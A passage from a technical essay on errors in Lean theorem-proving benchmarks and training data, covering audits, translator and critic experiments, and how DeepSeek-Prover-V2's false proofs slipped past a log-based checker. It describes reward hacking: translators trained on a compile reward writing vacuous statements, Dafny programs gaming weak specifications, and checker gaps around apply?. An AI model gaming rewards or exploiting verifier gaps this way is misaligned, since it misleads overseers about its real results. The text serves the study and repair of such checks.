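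Other audits of the same benchmarks give different figures. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, had experts label both benchmarks and reported semantic errors in 16.4 percent of miniF2F and 38.5 percent of ProofNet. Ospanov and colleagues found discrepancies in more than half of miniF2F. *Fyan* (2026) tests a formalization system on Chen and colleagues' 859 labeled items, but leaves out ten that no longer compile after changes to Mathlib and 14 that are definitions with nothing to prove.

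The auditors also disagree about what counts as an error. One miniF2F problem has an equation with three fractions, and its formal statement includes three hypotheses that the denominators are not zero. Ospanov and colleagues deleted these as hints that the competitors never received. But in the ProverBench thread, Joseph Myers, who formalizes IMO problems, described a convention of adding such hypotheses unless they are sufficiently obvious, because ordinary mathematics implicitly assumes that denominators are not zero. Under that convention, deleting them could make the statement unfaithful. An error rate for miniF2F therefore means little unless the reader knows which standard was used, although both sides would agree about mathd_algebra_275.

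### An automated audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited miniF2F, ProofNet, ProverBench, CombiBench and FormalMATH, which has 5,560 problems from school to undergraduate level. Several of these benchmarks exist in competing versions, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems in total. The programs they wrote for the audit take little compute because they examine only the formal statement.

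For most hazards, a checker looks for a risky operation and then tries to show that it is safe. When it meets a − b on natural numbers, for example, it runs a few standard Lean tactics to try to prove b ≤ a from the theorem's hypotheses, and reports a finding only if they fail. One FormalMATH problem defines a set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5 for positive whole numbers b, and the task is to prove that the set contains every number of the form a² + 1. Nothing guarantees that 4b ≤ b². For b = 1 the correct value is 2, but Lean computes 1 − 4 as 0 and gets 5. The smallest number in Lean's version of the set is 5, so the set omits 2 = 1² + 1 and the theorem is false. Similar checkers look for division by a possible zero, whole-number division that rounds, and square roots or logarithms of numbers that may be negative.

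Other checkers prove that a fault exists. One searches for a counterexample among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. A third reports any axiom that the problem file declares.

The checkers made 4,833 findings, of which Ammanamanchi and colleagues count 398 as mechanically certified. (One passage of their paper gives 399, but the figures for the 13 versions add up to 398.)

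| Version | Problems | Findings | Certified faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| FormalMATH Lite, a subset | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet# | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Ospanov and colleagues, competition version | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| miniF2F, Ospanov and colleagues, simplified version | 488 | 181 | 8 |
| miniF2F, Kaiyu Yang's Lean 4 port | 488 | 135 | 6 |
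| The same port in November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| Harmonic's statements, original split | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| miniF2F test half, Kimina version | 244 | 37 | 1 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Dividing 4,833 by 10,318 would give a meaningless error rate. The two Harmonic rows contain the same statements, so every finding in them counts twice, and one carelessly written statement can trigger several checkers. Many findings are also harmless. The researchers labeled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were false alarms, often because the needed condition was part of a variable's type, which the checker didn't inspect. Even among the certified faults, half (199) are axiom declarations in ProverBench. Declaring an axiom is poor practice, but, as Zhu observed, the axiom may be true.

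The checkers also miss many errors because they are not given the English problem. Leaving out half of the 1983 Olympiad problem introduces no risky operation or contradiction, so no checker could report it. Che and colleagues' tool also uses counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses as evidence. In a test on 1,527 labeled statements, 88 to 96 percent of those it flagged were unfaithful. That figure does not count unfaithful statements the tool missed, and Che and colleagues leave the final judgment to a human reviewer.

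Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore also tried language models, which can compare the English with the Lean. On 92 problems with known labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of the errors it reported were real. Such a model can reduce how much a human has to read, but it can't replace human review.

A benchmark can stay faulty through years of use and repair. Ospanov and colleagues describe both of their corrected versions as fully verified, with a formal proof of every problem. Yet the automated audit certified eight faults in each, three of them counterexamples, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. Provers can help find the remaining false statements. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a proving system that can return a machine-checked disproof when given a false statement.

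To see how repairs affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems whose certified faults had made them impossible to prove. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's smaller model then solved 3 of them and Kimina-Prover solved 2, where both had solved none before. Repairs can also lower scores: the provers they tested did worse on ProofNet# than on ProofNet, because the repairs had restored conditions that the weaker statements lacked. The two effects can partly cancel, so an unchanged overall score is not evidence that a benchmark is sound.

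### From benchmarks to training statements

Benchmarks are small, and people have read at least some of them closely. By contrast, *Aristotle* (2025) reports that Harmonic's training dataset was too large to formalize by hand, so the company built an automatic translator. An audit of a benchmark can show which mistakes occur in Lean and which of them automatic checks can catch, but not how often a particular translating model makes them.

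Models differ a lot in how often their formal statements fail to say what was meant. *Lean-GAP* (2026) compared several models on graduate algebra problems and counted statements that compile but have no content. Some of these claim that an object exists without putting any condition on it, such as `∃ x, True`. GPT-5 wrote 54 of this kind, a specialized Goedel translator 66 and DeepSeek-R1 only 2, but DeepSeek-R1 tended to write `True` in place of the conclusion.

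Direct tests of machine translation suggest that errors are common. Che and colleagues cite a test on 227 graduate-level statements in which a GPT-5.2 agent with tools produced Lean that compiled 87.2 percent of the time and was faithful to the original 57.7 percent of the time. Some errors come from the source. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses 227 statements from four university textbooks and flags 18 that are false as printed or lost their context during extraction, so even a perfect translation of these would be bad training material. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) reported that at least 20 percent of its machine-written statements were incorrect even after quality filtering. Its developers had the model try to prove and disprove each statement at the same time, which is one of several ways to filter training statements.

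Developers usually rely on a language model to judge whether a translation is faithful, and its judgments can be badly wrong when a system samples many translations. Ospanov and colleagues tested the Herald translator on miniF2F with up to 128 attempts per problem. The automated judge put its success rate on the test half at 97.5 percent, while human Lean experts put it at 62.7 percent. For the Kimina translator, the figures were 98.4 and 90.6 percent. With a single attempt per problem, the judge was too strict, approving 58.6 percent of Kimina's translations when the experts approved 88.1 percent. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that the judge hallucinates more when it has more attempts to assess. Selection alone may explain the inflated rates, since one mistaken approval in 128 attempts is enough to count a problem as a success. The same mechanism concentrates loophole proofs in expert iteration.

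A judge can also miss a contradiction that is spread over several hypotheses. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A model translated the Lean back into English, and the translation was judged faithful to the original. A reviewer of the proof later discovered that two of the hypotheses contradicted each other. The project has since added a test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory.

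A training loop also favors statements that a translation error has made easy, so their share of the whole pool understates their share of the problems a prover solves. On miniF2F the difference is small. Excessively simplified problems make up 18 percent of the test half and 21 percent of the problems that Goedel-Prover's second version solved there, because that prover solved most of the benchmark. In a pool where most correctly translated problems are too hard for the prover, the oversimplified ones should make up a much larger share of those it solves.

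Provers can expose some of these mistakes. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) ran two small provers on the output of three translation models. Together they proved a version of 45.8 percent of the statements and exposed 5.4 percent as unfaithful. The larger prover alone caught 4.8 percent and the smaller one 3.6 percent. Since adding a second prover exposed more errors, 5.4 percent is best read as a minimum.

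*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which translates mathematical reasoning into Lean to check it, comes closest to auditing proved statements. Of the 314 statements its system proved, 22.9 percent were trivial, of the form X = X, and another third were true but irrelevant to the problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, for example, one statement claimed only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. The paper estimates that about 43 percent of the proved statements were faithful to their problems. That estimate rests on 45 examples read by one person, with only six in some categories. The statements also came from a system for grading answers, whose mistakes may differ from those in a prover's training pool. But they all had accepted proofs, and a training loop keeps statements with accepted proofs.

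## Experiments with models that write the statements they train on

Developers usually get new statements for a prover from a model that either translates existing problems into Lean or writes its own conjectures. They can keep that model fixed and discard its bad output, or they can train it too, in which case they have to decide what to reward.

The obvious rewards for translation all leave a way to score without translating faithfully. `theorem t : True` earns a reward for compiling, and it also earns a reward for being proved by a prover, because its proof is one word. A reward based on a judge's verdict is only as reliable as the judge. Conjectures that a model invents don't have to match an original statement, but they can still be false, vacuous or too easy to be useful for training.

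### A translator rewarded for compiling

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tests the first of these rewards directly. The paper mainly studies whether one model can catch another cheating by reading its written reasoning, but one of its experiments trains a model to translate English statements into Lean. The experiment started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open coding model, and used about 1,000 statements from miniF2F and ProofNet. The model wrote 16 translations of each statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A translation earned 1 if it compiled and 0 if it didn't, and training ran for 1,000 steps.

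A separate language model judged each translation against the English, but its verdict did not affect the reward. In a control run, a translation earned the reward only if it compiled and the judge accepted it. The researchers repeated both runs with Google's Gemma-4-12B.

| Model and reward | Compiles but unfaithful | Compiles and faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, compiling only | 85.1% | 13.6% |
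| Qwen, compiling and judge | 7.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma, compiling only, start of training | 5.6% | 16.5% |
| Gemma, compiling only, end of training | 83.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma, compiling and judge | 3.7% | 23.2% |

By the end of training, nearly everything the compile-only Qwen model wrote was valid Lean, but only about one in seven of those statements was faithful to the English. Only about 41 percent of the control model's translations compiled, but more than four in five of those were faithful. Gemma wrote fewer faithful statements after training on the compile reward than before.

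Anwar and colleagues encouraged the models to cheat in their two other settings, using examples of cheating in one and hints in the prompt in the other. The Lean prompt had no such hint. Before training, the Qwen model already tended to drop quantifiers or replace a general condition with one specific case, so the reward could reinforce these errors.

The control figures are probably too favorable, because the same kind of judge supplied both the reward and the score, and a translator can learn which errors a judge misses. There were also only two Qwen runs of each type. But neither point explains much of the gap between 85 and 7 percent. No prover tried to prove the statements in this experiment. In a full loop, the emptiest statements would be the easiest to prove and would enter the training data first.

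### Training the critic instead

In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to judge translations and kept the translator unchanged. They used reinforcement learning on 4,000 translations, half of them wrong, and rewarded the critic when its verdict matched an expert's label. In their pipeline, an existing translator writes a statement, Lean compiles it, and the critic compares it with the English. If either check fails, the translator tries again, up to 200 times.

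The researchers checked translations of 50 competition problems by hand. With one attempt per problem, 38 percent were correct. Retrying until Lean accepted the statement raised this to 54 percent, and retrying until the critic accepted it too gave 84 percent. Compiling was a helpful signal here because the translator never learned from it. Filtering removed broken statements without changing what the translator tended to write, whereas in the experiment by Anwar and colleagues the model learned from the same signal and began to write different statements.

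The best critic that Peng and colleagues trained still accepted 14.4 percent of the wrong translations and rejected 11.6 percent of the right ones on a test of 500 pairs, half of them wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 17.2 percent of the wrong ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 60 percent. Newer models probably do better, but each retry gives a critic another chance to accept a wrong translation, so any such error rate matters more on hard problems.

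Take the best critic's error rates, and suppose 54 percent of the translations that compile are right. Then the share of accepted translations that are right is

0.54 × 0.884 / (0.54 × 0.884 + 0.46 × 0.144) ≈ 0.88

which is close to the 84 percent that the hand check found. Now take a problem so awkward that only one compiling translation in 100 is right. The same formula gives about 0.06, so a translation that the critic accepts is almost certainly wrong. (This assumes that the critic judges each attempt independently.) Such problems are also the ones that use up the retries. In a sample of 500 problems, 12.6 percent had an accepted translation after one attempt and 52.8 percent after 200.

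The pipeline, with a second, stronger critic at the end, produced a corpus of 285,957 statements that the paper calls "fully verified". In the researchers' hand checks, accuracy ranged from 69 to 100 percent depending on the source of the problems. The largest source, which supplies about 70 percent of the corpus, was 73 percent accurate. Weighting each rate by the size of its source gives about 77 percent overall, so more than one statement in five is probably wrong. The researchers were strict, though, and judged only 84 percent of a sample from an older public dataset to be accurate.

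### Searching for a disproof or a contradiction

Other filters use Lean itself, and so need no judge. The oldest is to try to prove the opposite. DeepSeek's first prover, in 2024, searched for a proof and a disproof together, and whichever search finished first settled the matter. For the faulty subtraction theorem n − m + m = n, the second search needs a single counterexample:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n m : ℕ, n - m + m = n :=
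  fun h => absurd (h 0 1) (by decide)
```

Here `h 0 1` is the claim that 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 in the natural numbers, which `decide` computes to be false. The filter removes the statement without anyone having to read it.

A negation search cannot catch a vacuous statement, however. If no x satisfies the hypotheses, then no x satisfies the hypotheses and violates the conclusion, so the negation is false and has no proof. The original, meanwhile, has a very short one. Catching it takes another search, which keeps the hypotheses and replaces the conclusion with `False`:

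```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x > 3) (h₂ : x < 3) :
    False := by linarith
```

If the prover derives a contradiction from a statement's hypotheses, the hypotheses are inconsistent. If it fails to, they may still be inconsistent in a way it couldn't find. Similarly, a false statement with an obscure counterexample stays in the pool when the prover fails to prove its negation. Neither search detects statements that are true but too weak, such as miniF2F's version of a 1983 Olympiad problem, which asks for only half of the original.

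### Proving two answers to one problem

A newer test catches some of the true but weak statements. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* uses the fact that many school and competition problems have exactly one answer. A model translates the problem into a Lean statement that includes a candidate answer, and a program then removes the answer to leave a template. The prover receives the template and a list of candidates, then writes a proof and lists the values for which it predicts the proof will work. Lean checks the proof with each of the first two values filled in. If two different answers pass, the template can't be a faithful version of a problem that has only one.

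One example asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation forgot the 4 and asked only for a number that divides 12. Written out in Lean, that comes to:

```lean
example : 3 ∣ 12 := by norm_num
example : 6 ∣ 12 := by norm_num
```

The versions with 3 and 6 both compile, though only 3 is right. A faithful version would assume k × 4 = 12 and ask for a proof that k = 3, and it would have no proof if 3 were replaced with 6. The test also catches vacuous statements. In mathd_algebra_275, the hypothesis reduces to 1 = 1/5, which is false, so the same one-line proof still works when the answer is changed from 121/25 to 7.

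This test exposed 5.4 percent of the machine translations. All of these came from the 46 percent that had an accepted proof, so the test exposed about 12 percent of the proved statements. The share was much higher on problems from the AIME, a hard American competition. In the 2024 set, 23.9 percent of statements were proved and 11.7 percent were exposed. In the 2025 set, the figures were 20.3 and 12.2 percent. So about half of the proved statements in the 2024 set, and about 60 percent in the 2025 set, were provably different from the original problems. Each set has only 30 problems, but selection predicts this higher share on harder problems.

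A better translator helps. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements, the test exposed 11 of 626 problems, or 1.8 percent.

The provers in this work earned a reward of 1 for a proof that worked for one answer and 2 for a proof that worked for two or more, so training gave them extra reward for finding that a statement was broken. With five attempts per statement, a trained model with 1.7 billion parameters exposed 2.7 percent of statements as broken. Leanstral 1.5, a 119-billion-parameter prover without this training, exposed 1.9 percent and had nearly the same proof rate. The comparison is rough because Leanstral failed some attempts by altering the template. The result makes Thomas Zhu's guess about DeepSeek-Prover-V2, that a prover may learn during training to exploit formalization errors, a little more plausible. If a reward can teach a small model to look for broken statements,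 an ordinary reward might unintentionally do the same when enough of the training statements are broken.

The test misses many translation mistakes. If the translator had written 3 candies per child instead of 4, the only provable answer would be 4, so the test would find no second answer and miss the mistake. The prover may also fail to prove a second answer when one exists. The test can't be used on problems that ask for a proof, because they have no answer to swap.

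Letting the prover supply the answer opens a loophole of its own, since the prover is then writing part of the statement. Asked to find all real x with x² = 4, it can propose the set of all x with x² = 4:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) :
    x ^ 2 = 4 ↔ x ∈ {y : ℝ | y ^ 2 = 4} := Iff.rfl
```

`Iff.rfl` proves that a statement is equivalent to itself, and Lean correctly accepts it. Researchers had already seen this shortcut lead to reward hacking in training. The two-answer method lets the prover propose an answer only when all the given candidates are whole numbers or decimals, and the proposed answer must be one too. It also uses an algebra program to keep equal values such as 2 and 2.00 from counting as two answers.

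### Votes by several judges

Developers who rely on language-model judges often ask for more than one verdict, hoping that the judges will not all make the same mistake. The statements that the two-answer test exposed can be used to check this, because two accepted proofs show, without relying on anyone's opinion, that each statement is wrong. The researchers pooled all their runs, including some extra experiments, and gave the 225 distinct exposed statements, each with its English problem, to Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra.

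Both judges called 187 of them (83 percent) unfaithful. Gemini wrongly accepted 37 as faithful, and GPT-6 Astra wrongly accepted 17. If their mistakes were independent, both judges would have accepted the same statement about three times. Instead, Gemini accepted all 17 statements that GPT-6 Astra accepted, so requiring both votes would have let through the same statements as using GPT-6 Astra alone.

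The researchers then told the judges that Lean had accepted two values for each of those 17 statements, and asked why they had judged the statements faithful. Both judges reversed all 17 verdicts. The reversals are weak evidence about the judges' ability, because models often change their answers when a question implies that they were wrong. The proofs Lean accepted are better evidence that the statements are unfaithful.

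### Comparing a translation with a trusted one

If someone has already written a correct formal version of a problem, a program can compare a new translation with it. Different correct translations rarely match word for word, so the natural test is to have Lean prove that each statement implies the other. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, explain why this accepts far too much. Mathlib contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational, so Lean accepts their equivalence:

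```lean
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => by norm_num⟩
```

Each half proves its conclusion without using its assumption, as the underscore indicates. Any two provable statements are equivalent in this sense, so more unrelated pairs pass as the prover improves. With two of the four prompts that the researchers tried, a language model proved both directions for about two in five of the pairs that did not mean the same thing.

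SemantEq allows only four kinds of step in a proof of equivalence: logical rearrangement, such as changing the order of conditions; rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library; adding a variable or filling one in; and weakening, such as dropping part of a conjunction. A chain of these steps must lead from each statement to the other. The steps only rephrase, so a proof that ignores the assumption and proves the conclusion directly does not qualify. The program checks the finished proof term rather than the tactic script, because a script can mention an assumption without using it.

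On 1,303 labeled pairs derived from ProofNet, SemantEq's search, which uses no language model, found 65.6 percent of the true matches and accepted no false ones. An earlier method called BEq+ found 61.8 percent and accepted ten false matches. On 100 non-matching pairs that the researchers chose to test SemantEq's safeguards, BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq accepted none. When a language model wrote the proofs and SemantEq only audited them, the audit accepted 330 of 407 true matches and no false ones.

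As a reward for a translator, this check is much harder to cheat than a judge's opinion, though a reward that rejects a fifth or a third of correct rewordings would also push the translator to copy the reference's phrasing. The check requires a reference, so it suits benchmarks with reviewed statements but not a million new problems that nobody has formalized. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it also accepts translations that copy an error from the reference.

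### Conjectures that the prover can barely prove

Some training loops use no source problems. In 2025 Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma presented STP, the Self-play Theorem Prover, in which one language model acts as both conjecturer and prover. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), the conjecturer proposes new theorem statements just beyond the prover's current ability, and the prover tries to prove both these and the original training theorems by expert iteration. The conjecturer trains toward statements that the current prover can barely prove, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026).

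This target is a defense against trivial conjectures. If the prover succeeds on every attempt, the conjecture is too easy, and if it never succeeds, the conjecture is too hard or false. As the prover improves, conjectures that used to be suitable become too easy, so the conjecturer has to write harder ones.

The target depends only on how often the prover succeeds, so it can also be met by a vacuous conjecture whose contradiction is hard to find, or by a false conjecture if the acceptance check has a gap. At the loophole rate of 0.005 from round two of the invented example, 64 attempts at a false statement produce at least one accepted proof 27 percent of the time. In those cases there are almost always only one or two accepted proofs, as there would be for a hard, true theorem. The conjecturer would then be rewarded for writing more such false statements. This is worse than in a translated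 pool, where the number of false statements stays fixed.

In games such as chess and Go, self-play discourages tricks because one player's gain is the other's loss. The 2026 paper on self-play theory points out that the conjecturer and prover cooperate. Both gain when a loophole proof passes, and only the check discourages such proofs. None of these papers reports that this happened with STP. Its known problems are milder, and *LeanConjecturer* (2025) lists unstable training and conjectures that cluster on a few topics even when the starting examples are varied.

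### When a wrong statement is still a good exercise

Many developers don't worry much about mistranslated statements, and their argument is reasonable. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a prover learns real mathematics from an accepted proof even if the textbook posed a different problem. Similarly, a student who misreads an exercise but correctly solves the misread version still gets practice.

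Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a translation model turned around one million informal problems into Lean. AlphaProof, the system behind the silver-medal result, trained by trying to prove or disprove the translated statements. It could therefore learn even from a false translation, because the disproof is a valid proof. A press summary from Nature Asia (2025) puts the translated corpus at 80 million statements. If both figures describe the same training set, that is about 80 formal versions of each problem, too many to require that every one be faithful.

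The argument holds for nontrivial statements that are true or that the prover can disprove, such as the miniF2F equation with the extra division-by-zero cases.

The argument is weaker for trivial statements, and how much harm they do depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning as Ren and colleagues ran it, a statement that every attempt proves only wastes computing time, because no attempt scores above average and the model learns nothing. Expert iteration makes no such comparison, so each trivial statement adds a trivial proof to the training data. The most damaging statements have a shortcut that the prover finds only occasionally. If only a few attempts exploit a contradiction in the hypotheses, those few score far above average, and the model learns to look for contradictions.

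Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, shows this kind of learning with programs in place of theorems. Tan trained a model to write code in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks that a program meets a formal specification. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, where a program scored 1 if it passed the verifier and got partial credit if it only compiled. For a packing problem whose specification required only that the result be at least zero, the model wrote a program that returned 0. In another task, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier correctly accepted them.

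This model did not write its own specifications, which came from a public benchmark. Tan looked closely at only five tasks, but on those the model's programs became short and nearly identical during training, which suggests the practice was not useful. Tan then used a language model to remove unfaithful, leaky and very easy tasks from a wider benchmark, leaving 1,149 of 2,334. Held-out reward on these tasks peaked at 0.247. The drop from the earlier score doesn't measure how much of that score came from shortcuts, since the new tasks were also harder.

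Whether wrong statements do harm therefore depends largely on where the errors come from. A translator that is not being trained makes errors more or less by accident, and many of the resulting statements are true and interesting. When a translator is trained on a compile reward, it makes errors because they earn reward, and its pool fills up with statements that have nothing to prove. The claim that wrong statements are harmless is based on experience with translators that were not being trained, and the results from Anwar and colleagues suggest that it would not hold for those trained on a compile reward.

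Nor does the argument extend from practice to scoring. For the Olympiad itself, Google DeepMind had people translate the six problems by hand.

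## The false proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof of the vacuous mathd_algebra_275 was valid, but the statement was wrong. The prover also received credit for files that proved nothing. DeepSeek published the model on April 30, 2025, and within a day readers on the Lean community's chat forum had found three such files. They tested the files and argued about them publicly for most of a week. DeepSeek took little part in the discussion, so much less is known about what happened during training than about the files.

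### Training and checking the prover

The prover comes in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. To create the first training examples, the company's general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, split hard problems into subgoals, and a small prover worked on each separately. Ren and colleagues then combined the finished proofs with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. In direct mode, the resulting model writes the Lean proof straight away, and in reasoning mode it first thinks at length in English. According to the paper, expert iteration trained the direct mode, and later reinforcement learning improved the reasoning mode.

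Ren and colleagues built the 7B model from the base model of their previous prover, V1.5. They trained it on attempts that the 671B model had generated during reinforcement learning and on direct-mode proofs from expert iteration, then put it through the same reinforcement learning stage as the 671B model.

V2 kept V1.5's testing environment, including Lean 4.9.0, which was about ten months old by then. Huajian Xin, who worked on V1.5, told the forum that V1.5's check was "very straightforward" and relied on Lean's messages, and that V2 should work the same way. A file passed if the log contained no error and no warning about `sorry`, and the program did not check whether the theorem now existed in Lean.

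### An odd score on PutnamBench

The original paper gave these scores, each at the largest number of attempts per problem that the researchers tried:

| Model and mode | miniF2F test | ProofNet test | PutnamBench (of 658) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct | 75.0% | 24.7% | 23 |
| 7B, reasoning | 82.0% | 29.6% | 11 |
| 671B, direct | 78.3% | 31.2% | 16 |
| 671B, reasoning | 88.9% | 37.1% | 49 |

In direct mode, the 7B model came last on miniF2F and ProofNet but second on PutnamBench, where it beat the 671B model in the same mode. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues reported that the 7B model had solved 13 Putnam problems that the 671B model had missed, for a combined total of 62. They attributed this to its frequent use of `Cardinal.toNat`, a library function that converts the size of a set to a natural number, and printed two of the proofs in an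 appendix.

One of these, `putnam_2005_a4`, is about limiting the size of an all-ones block inside a square grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The other, `putnam_2007_b4`, is about counting the pairs of polynomials that satisfy a certain equation. A function about the sizes of sets does not look absurd in either.

### Finding the false proofs

Wang Jingting, who had been running the 7B model locally, pointed out on May 1 that both appendix proofs used `apply?` and seemed to establish nothing else of substance. Jason Rute agreed that something looked wrong, because the proof he read used few of the problem's assumptions. He reasoned that either the benchmark's statement or DeepSeek's checker was faulty. Marco Dos Santos ran the first proof through the Kimina Lean Server and found that it depended on a `sorry`. Pietro Monticone then tested both proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and found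 them incomplete.

DeepSeek had released its miniF2F proofs but not its other Putnam proofs. Auguste Poiroux checked all the miniF2F proofs with his own tool and reported no problems. Monticone replied that one proof in the validation half contained `apply?`. Poiroux looked at it and thought it was fine until he realized he had misread `apply?` as the similar command `exact?`. Although he was an experienced Lean user looking for this very problem, he had missed it because, like DeepSeek, he relied on Lean's messages, and his tool had never received the warning about `sorry`.

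The miniF2F problem is to prove that if n nonnegative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. DeepSeek's file first states that the average of m nonnegative numbers is at least the m-th root of their product (the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means), but it has `apply?` in place of a proof of that inequality.

The file's version of the inequality is also false, because the prover made the same mistake that made mathd_algebra_275 vacuous. It wrote the root as a power with exponent 1/m, which Lean rounds down to 0 whenever m is at least 2. As written, the inequality therefore requires every pair of nonnegative numbers to have an average of at least 1, which fails for two zeros. The original inequality is true, but no valid proof could have filled the gap in the file.

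### How a failed proof produced no error

`apply?` is a command for use while writing a proof. It searches the library for theorems that might help prove the current goal and prints suggestions. If one of them finishes the goal, `apply?` uses it. Otherwise it closes the goal with a hidden `sorry`, so that the user can keep working without an error message. Leaving `apply?` in a finished proof is therefore usually the same as leaving a `sorry`, and Lean normally gives a warning.

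Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why the warning was missing. Lean distinguishes the ordinary `sorry` that a person writes from the synthetic `sorry` that Lean inserts after an error so that it can keep processing the file. Lean hides later messages that involve a synthetic `sorry`, since most of them would be consequences of an error it has already reported. This works only if any code that inserts a synthetic `sorry` reports an error first. In Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` inserted one without reporting an error.

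That alone did not get a false proof past the check. A short false theorem "proved" by `apply?` still produced the warning in Lean 4.9.0, because Lean issues it later, when it adds the theorem to its environment. The false proofs also needed something to stop Lean from reaching that stage.

Lean assigns types to numbered levels, partly to rule out paradoxes such as a set of all sets. The ordinary number types are at the bottom level. Cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, exist separately at every level, so a proof that uses them has to fix the level. Rute posted a toy example in which `Cardinal.toNat` leaves the level open. To "prove" that any two numbers n and m are equal, the example converts n to a cardinal and back, equates the result with m converted to a cardinal and back, and then simplifies that to m. The first and last steps are trivial. The middle step contains the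 whole claim, and the example uses `apply?` for it.

Lean makes the open level a parameter of the theorem, but the statement that n equals m doesn't contain that parameter, so Lean raises an error. The error message includes the proof, which contains a synthetic `sorry`, so Lean hides the message. It still abandons the theorem before the next step, which would have passed the proof to the kernel and issued the warning about `sorry`. In the miniF2F file, the open level came from the notation `Type*`, which stands for a type at an arbitrary level, instead of from `Cardinal.toNat`.

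Lean then reached the end of the file without reporting an error or a `sorry`, and without adding a theorem. DeepSeek's check counted this as a success. Replacing `apply?` with a plain `sorry` makes the hidden error appear, which explains Monticone's finding that the first Putnam proof would not compile after that change. This explanation is less certain for the second proof, which has the same two ingredients but is printed with broken indentation, and Zhu could not get it to run.

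Several standard checks had the same blind spot. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, set out which of them would have helped DeepSeek, and other participants ran most of them on Lean 4.9.0:

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the file in an editor | Passes | Lean hides the error and the warning |
| Building the project | Passes | Same |
| lean4checker | Passes | The saved file has no theorem to recheck |
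| `#print axioms` | Fails | Lean does not recognize the theorem's name |
| SafeVerify | Fails | The required theorem is missing |
| Rob Lewis's autograder for student homework | Fails | Same |

Rute called lean4checker the gold standard in general, and the Lean manual ranks it above `#print axioms`. Here `#print axioms`, though weaker, caught the problem, but only by accident, because the command failed before it could list any axioms. The two tools at the bottom caught it because they start from a list of theorems the file should contain.

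### The separate fault in `#print axioms`

Zhu found a different bug while investigating the miniF2F proof in a newer version of Lean. In Lean 4.19.0, a theorem with an open type level and an ordinary `sorry` could enter one of Lean's records of the environment without entering the kernel's. `#print axioms` then reported that the theorem depended on no axioms.

For a few hours, the two bugs appeared to be the same. Rute wrote that the prover had probably exploited a flaw that even a diligent user of `#print axioms` would have missed, and later apologized for being too sensationalist. DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, where `#print axioms` did not have this flaw, and there is no sign that its pipeline ran the command. The newer bug also produces an error message, so even a check of the log alone would reject the file.

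### Which versions of Lean had the bug

Sources disagree about which versions the `apply?` bug affected because it had two forms. The form in DeepSeek's proofs worked up to Lean 4.12.0. In 4.13.0 the developers moved the check for open levels to a later stage, and from then on Lean added the theorem and issued the warning about `sorry`. Zhu then found that, in the version current in May 2025, `apply?` could still pass silently inside definitions marked `partial`, which are rarer. The developers fixed that for 4.20.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give "prior to 4.20.0" as the affected range and cite the later fix, but they describe the mechanism that stopped working in 4.13.0.

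So DeepSeek could have avoided the false proofs by updating Lean, although no one had reported the bug at the time. But updating can break existing proofs. When a forum user called RexWang moved the released miniF2F proofs to 4.19.0, Lean rejected 73 of them, mostly because the library had renamed theorems. A prover trained on one version writes proofs for that version, and its developers would have to convert their stored proofs or check them again.

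### The re-checks and the revised scores

DeepSeek had released 439 miniF2F proofs, 217 for the test half and 222 for the validation half. RexWang ran `#print axioms` on them in Lean 4.9.0, and 438 passed. Only the `apply?` proof failed. GasStationManager adapted SafeVerify to that version and got the same result. In both that run and another user's, a second proof seemed to fail, but only because checking it took about 18 gigabytes of memory, more than their computers had. It passed when given enough memory. *ProofGate*, a later audit, also passes all 438.

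The false proof was in the validation half, so the headline test score of 88.9 percent did not change. The validation score fell by one problem out of 244.

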